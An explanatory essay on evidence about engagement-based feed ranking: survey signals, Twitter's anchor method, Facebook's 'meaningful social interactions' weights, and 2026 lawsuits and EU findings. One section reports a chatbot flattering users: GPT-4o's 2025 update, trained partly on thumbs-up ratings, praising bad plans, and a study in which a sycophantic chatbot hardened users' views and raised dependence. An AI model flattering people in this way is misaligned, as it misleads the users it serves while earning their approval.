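Outside researchers can usually follow a few thousand people for a few weeks, while a platform can test a ranking rule on millions of users and keep a comparison group on the old rule for years. Most of the results never leave the company. The public learns about the rest when employees publish them, somebody leaks them, or a court or regulator demands documents.

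### Surveys, quality scores and buttons

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of what companies have learned about signals other than engagement. It grew out of a one-day workshop where staff from seven large platforms described private results without attributing them to their companies. Platforms can ask users about individual posts, score posts for quality regardless of who is viewing them, or offer controls such as "see less like this". They judge the results partly by retention, meaning whether users keep coming back.

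Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about single posts. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a short video matches their interests, and trains part of its ranking model on the answers, as Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, finds that the use of surveys in recommendation is "far from pervasive".

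It is hard to predict how users who never see a survey would answer it. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers. A feed built on such predictions would be a much rougher guide to what people want than the experimental Twitter feed that researchers built from each user's own answers.

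Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar, and on five-point scales most people answer 4 or 5. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. A survey result that a platform cites to defend its ranking may therefore partly reflect the platform's choice of a question that gave the result it wanted.

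User controls are informative, but few people use them. When Meta let users choose to hide like counts, 0.72 per cent did so, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Most users probably never considered the setting, so neither figure reliably measures what people want. Facebook's negative feedback buttons were also rarely used, but after the company added a prediction of dislikes to its ranking, users rated posts 3.3 per cent higher on the "worth your time" question, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

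### Losing clicks first

In three cases that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the early effect of a change had the opposite sign to the later one.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks as a goal (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
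| Facebook removes some quality rules for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |

Platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after testing it for one or two weeks. A manager who looked only at early engagement would have rejected both of YouTube's changes and adopted Facebook's. The model of niche items predicts the same mistake.

These are only three cases, reported without margins of error, and companies have little reason to publicise a quality rule that drove users away. There is less evidence on surveys. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but some of their other surveys were not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence either way.

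Participants also said that quality and engagement often conflict, especially in posts about politics and health. Outsiders can't easily check this by looking at feeds, because a post gets into a ranked feed by having high predicted engagement, high quality or both. Among the posts that get in, those low in one will therefore tend to be high in the other, even if the two are unrelated across all posts.

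### Inferring value from an anchor

Engineers who set weights by hand are guessing how much a reply or a long pause reveals about what a user values. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) estimated this from data on Twitter's recommended notifications. The method requires an "anchor", a behaviour whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

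A simplified version with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose that users value half of all notifications and press the button on 1 per cent of them. Every press falls on the unwanted half, so the press rate there is 2 per cent. If the press rate among notifications that users replied to is only 0.2 per cent, about a tenth of those were unwanted:

chance that a user values a notification they replied to = 1 − (press rate after a reply ÷ press rate among unwanted notifications) = 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9

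This works if replying does not itself affect whether someone presses the button. Clicking does affect this, because people often open a notification to find out what it is and only then dismiss it. When the researchers ignored this effect, a click appeared to lower the chance of value from the assumed 0.5 to 0.32. Once they included it in the model, a click raised the chance to 0.65, a reply to 0.93 and a pause of more than 12 seconds to 0.95.

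The correction depends on knowing how often people click on things they don't value. The researchers estimated this by comparing notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that the random ones were worthless and that half of the chosen ones were valuable. Much of the value the model assigns to a click therefore comes from assuming that the algorithm was already good at choosing valuable notifications. The researchers warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks will also get more of them for reasons other than value.

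The anchor can also miss content that users don't value. Someone who replies furiously to a post, or watches three more videos than intended, may never press "See less often", and the method will then treat the post and the videos as valued. The high figure for replies fits badly with the later finding that Democrats on X tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values. The researchers checked whether their estimates looked sensible but did not test whether users preferred notifications ranked this way, and they recommend comparing the estimates with survey answers. The method's main advantage may be that it requires the designer to state an assumption that a list of weights leaves hidden.

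### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, especially exchanges between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook but find that time more valuable. The company was replacing one kind of engagement with another that it thought better reflected users' welfare.

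The weights became public in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. The documents also suggested a more self-interested motive, since comments and other interactions had been declining and staff worried that people would eventually leave.

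Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and toxic posts were unusually common among reshares. European political parties also told them that the change to Facebook's ranking rewarded attacks. One party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. This is rare evidence of how ranking affects what creators write, but it is one party's estimate of its own behaviour, and the party had a reason to blame the algorithm for its negative campaigning.

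Tests on users had much less dramatic results. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal documents in which the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. But the same parties and publishers wrote for both groups, so the survey would have missed any harm from angrier posts.

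Facebook undid parts of the scheme in stages. It cut the weight of an angry reaction from five times that of a like in 2017 to zero by September 2020. The Washington Post reported in 2021, based on leaked documents, that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not change. In 2021 the company removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. It was slower to make changes that might reduce interactions. According to an internal 2020 memo quoted by the Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg did not want to extend a similar fix widely if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI).

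A Facebook spokeswoman told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. This is a fair answer to the claim that the 2018 change polarised whole countries, which the documents do not establish. It does not answer the narrower criticism that staff had found that particular weights promoted bad posts, and that the company took years to remove those weights. Removing the weight on the angry reaction seems not to have hurt the company.

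### A chatbot that learned to flatter

Explicit ratings can go wrong in much the same way as replies. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it, including bad plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in standard evaluations, and users in a small live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the evaluation and live-test results. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI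 changed several things at once, so its account doesn't prove that they caused it.

A controlled study suggests that a thumbs-up is no safer a signal to optimise for than a click, even though it is a more deliberate judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

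In this study, participants rated the flattering assistant higher and were more inclined to use it again, though it probably served them worse. This is uncertain because the study measured intentions after a brief exchange, and some participants may have been in the right. But flattery pushed people in the same direction whoever was at fault, and a company that tracked satisfaction and repeat use would have seen only favourable results.

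### Verdicts, settlements and preliminary findings

By December 2026, US lawsuits and European Commission investigations had gone well beyond leaked memos, but they were at very different legal stages.

| Proceeding | Result so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March 2026 | Meta and YouTube were negligent, and this was a substantial factor in one user's harm | Verdict, under appeal by Meta |
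| US states against Meta, August 2026 | Limits on teenagers' use and up to about $17 billion in payments | Settled, allegations undecided |
| Commission on TikTok's design, February 2026 | TikTok did not properly assess or reduce the risks | Preliminary |
| Commission on Instagram and Facebook, July 2026 | The same for Meta | Preliminary |
| Commission on TikTok's "For You" feed, November 2026 | The same for repeated recommendations of harmful content | Preliminary |

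The Los Angeles jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours and awarded the plaintiff $6 million (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). Half of that was punitive damages, of which Meta's share was $2.1 million. The plaintiff had accused the companies of failing to warn her of the risks (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

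A civil jury decides whether a claim about one person is more likely than not to be true. A "substantial factor" need not be the main cause, and the verdict does not estimate the platforms' effect on an average teenager. The verdict is compatible with the very small average effects in the deactivation experiments, because a product can badly hurt a few people while hardly affecting most. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". This is reasonable as a general claim, but the jury had to decide about one plaintiff.

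The case also covered infinite scroll and autoplay, so it does not show the effect of ranking alone. A $375 million verdict in New Mexico the day before has even less to do with ranking, because it concerned Meta's failure to protect children from predators.

The states' case against Meta might have tested the evidence more broadly, but it settled in the second week of trial. The states had alleged that Meta designed features that drive compulsive use by children and misled the public about the risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The settlement left those allegations undecided. The judge approved it the same day, PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reported. Under its terms, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and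 a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They also get the option of a feed without personalisation. In October Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff in the middle of another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), so that jury did not rule on Meta's part either.

### What the Commission has to prove

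The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks their systems create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Unlike the Los Angeles plaintiff, the Commission does not have to show that a feed harmed a particular user to find that a company broke these rules. Such a finding therefore does not measure how much harm occurred.

In February the Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The July findings against Meta are similar. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) proposes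 turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introducing screen-time breaks, and making the recommender "less engagement-oriented". Regulators should test screen-time breaks before relying on them, because a Chinese platform's bedtime reminders increased late-night use.

The November finding deals with ranking most directly. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Commission officials called it EU regulators' first challenge to the engagement-based recommendation system of a major social media platform. When a user repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, for example, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's warning that this can harm the mental health of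 minors and vulnerable adults.

The Commission uses "rabbit hole" to mean repetition of similar content, not recommendations that become steadily more extreme, so the tests with simulated accounts that found no automatic political rabbit hole on YouTube don't contradict the Commission. The mechanism is plausible, since someone with an eating disorder may be unable to look away from videos that make it worse. The Commission says it drew on internal data and documents in the two design cases, but its announcements don't include the data. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge how often such repetition occurs or how much harm follows.

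The companies can still inspect the files and reply. Fines could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary, calls the basis of the case against Meta "contestable". If the November finding survives, it will matter beyond TikTok, because other very large platforms have similar feeds and the same duties (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

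### Evidence that somebody chose to release

An outside team could not have withheld some quality rules from a random group of Facebook users for two years. Internal studies like that one are large enough to detect small effects and long enough to detect slow ones. But the public sees only a selection of them, because leakers release what alarms them, plaintiffs quote what helps their case, and companies publish what makes them look good. If a company ran 200 tests of changes that had no effect, about ten would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and anyone could use those ten to support a false claim.

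Selective release is less of a concern when a document goes against the interests of whoever released it. The survey of 100,000 people that found no effect on well-being came from the same kind of internal archive as the memos on anger, which suggests that the leaks did not consist only of damaging material. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing account of its own training. The type of evidence behind a memo also matters. A randomised comparison, even a leaked one, is stronger evidence than an employee's worry about European politics, even if that worry was well founded.

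### Would keeping users be enough?

Some people with experience of the industry think that the conflict between platforms and users is overstated. Contributors to Lawfare, drawing on two decades of working in and studying large platforms, argue that a platform that wants to last must foster "healthy and enjoyable connections" rather than look only at engagement. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, adds that platforms rank by predicted engagement because experiments show that doing so brings people back over the long run.

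The YouTube and Facebook cases support this argument, at least for clickbait. Someone who keeps falling for misleading headlines will eventually stop trusting the feed, so a company that plans for the long term has its own reasons to demote such headlines. Not every improvement reduces use, either. In the browser-extension experiment by Stray and colleagues, time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

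Retention is hard to optimise. A ranking formula may contain hundreds of terms, and finding the weights that keep the most users would take many large experiments lasting months, so companies can try only a few combinations. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to optimise for retention. A company that cares about the long run may therefore still rely mostly on two-week engagement figures.

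A larger problem with retention as a measure is that people return for reasons other than benefit. In the two-selves model, users keep coming back until the platform is worth nothing to them. TikTok users in the student study stayed partly because everyone else did, and participants who got a flattering chatbot wanted to use it again. Retention is still useful, but it only reveals harms that users notice and resent enough to leave over.

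Cooper and Arnao, who work at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, blame weak competition. Users find it hard to leave a network their friends are on, and revenue comes from advertisers, so platforms can neglect users' experience without losing many of them. TikTok did break into the market and force its rivals to change, but Cooper and Arnao argue that it competed by finding a better way to predict engagement, which helped advertisers much more than users. Their account describes what happened well, but it weakens their case for competition as a cure. If impulse drives much of people's use, new rivals may compete to exploit it.

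Under Meta's settlement with the states, the default daily limit for teenagers will drop from two hours to one, and the night-time block will grow from six hours to nine, if other platforms agree to similar terms. Meta will then also pay about $5 billion more, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Scientific American quotes a statement that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another", and the phone records of adults who left Instagram suggest a similar pattern. A company that makes its app easier to put down may mostly be sending its users to a competitor. If so, a rule that binds every platform would do more than good intentions or another entrant.

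Competition for users also does little for people who lose out without knowing it, such as those who never see a job advertisement.
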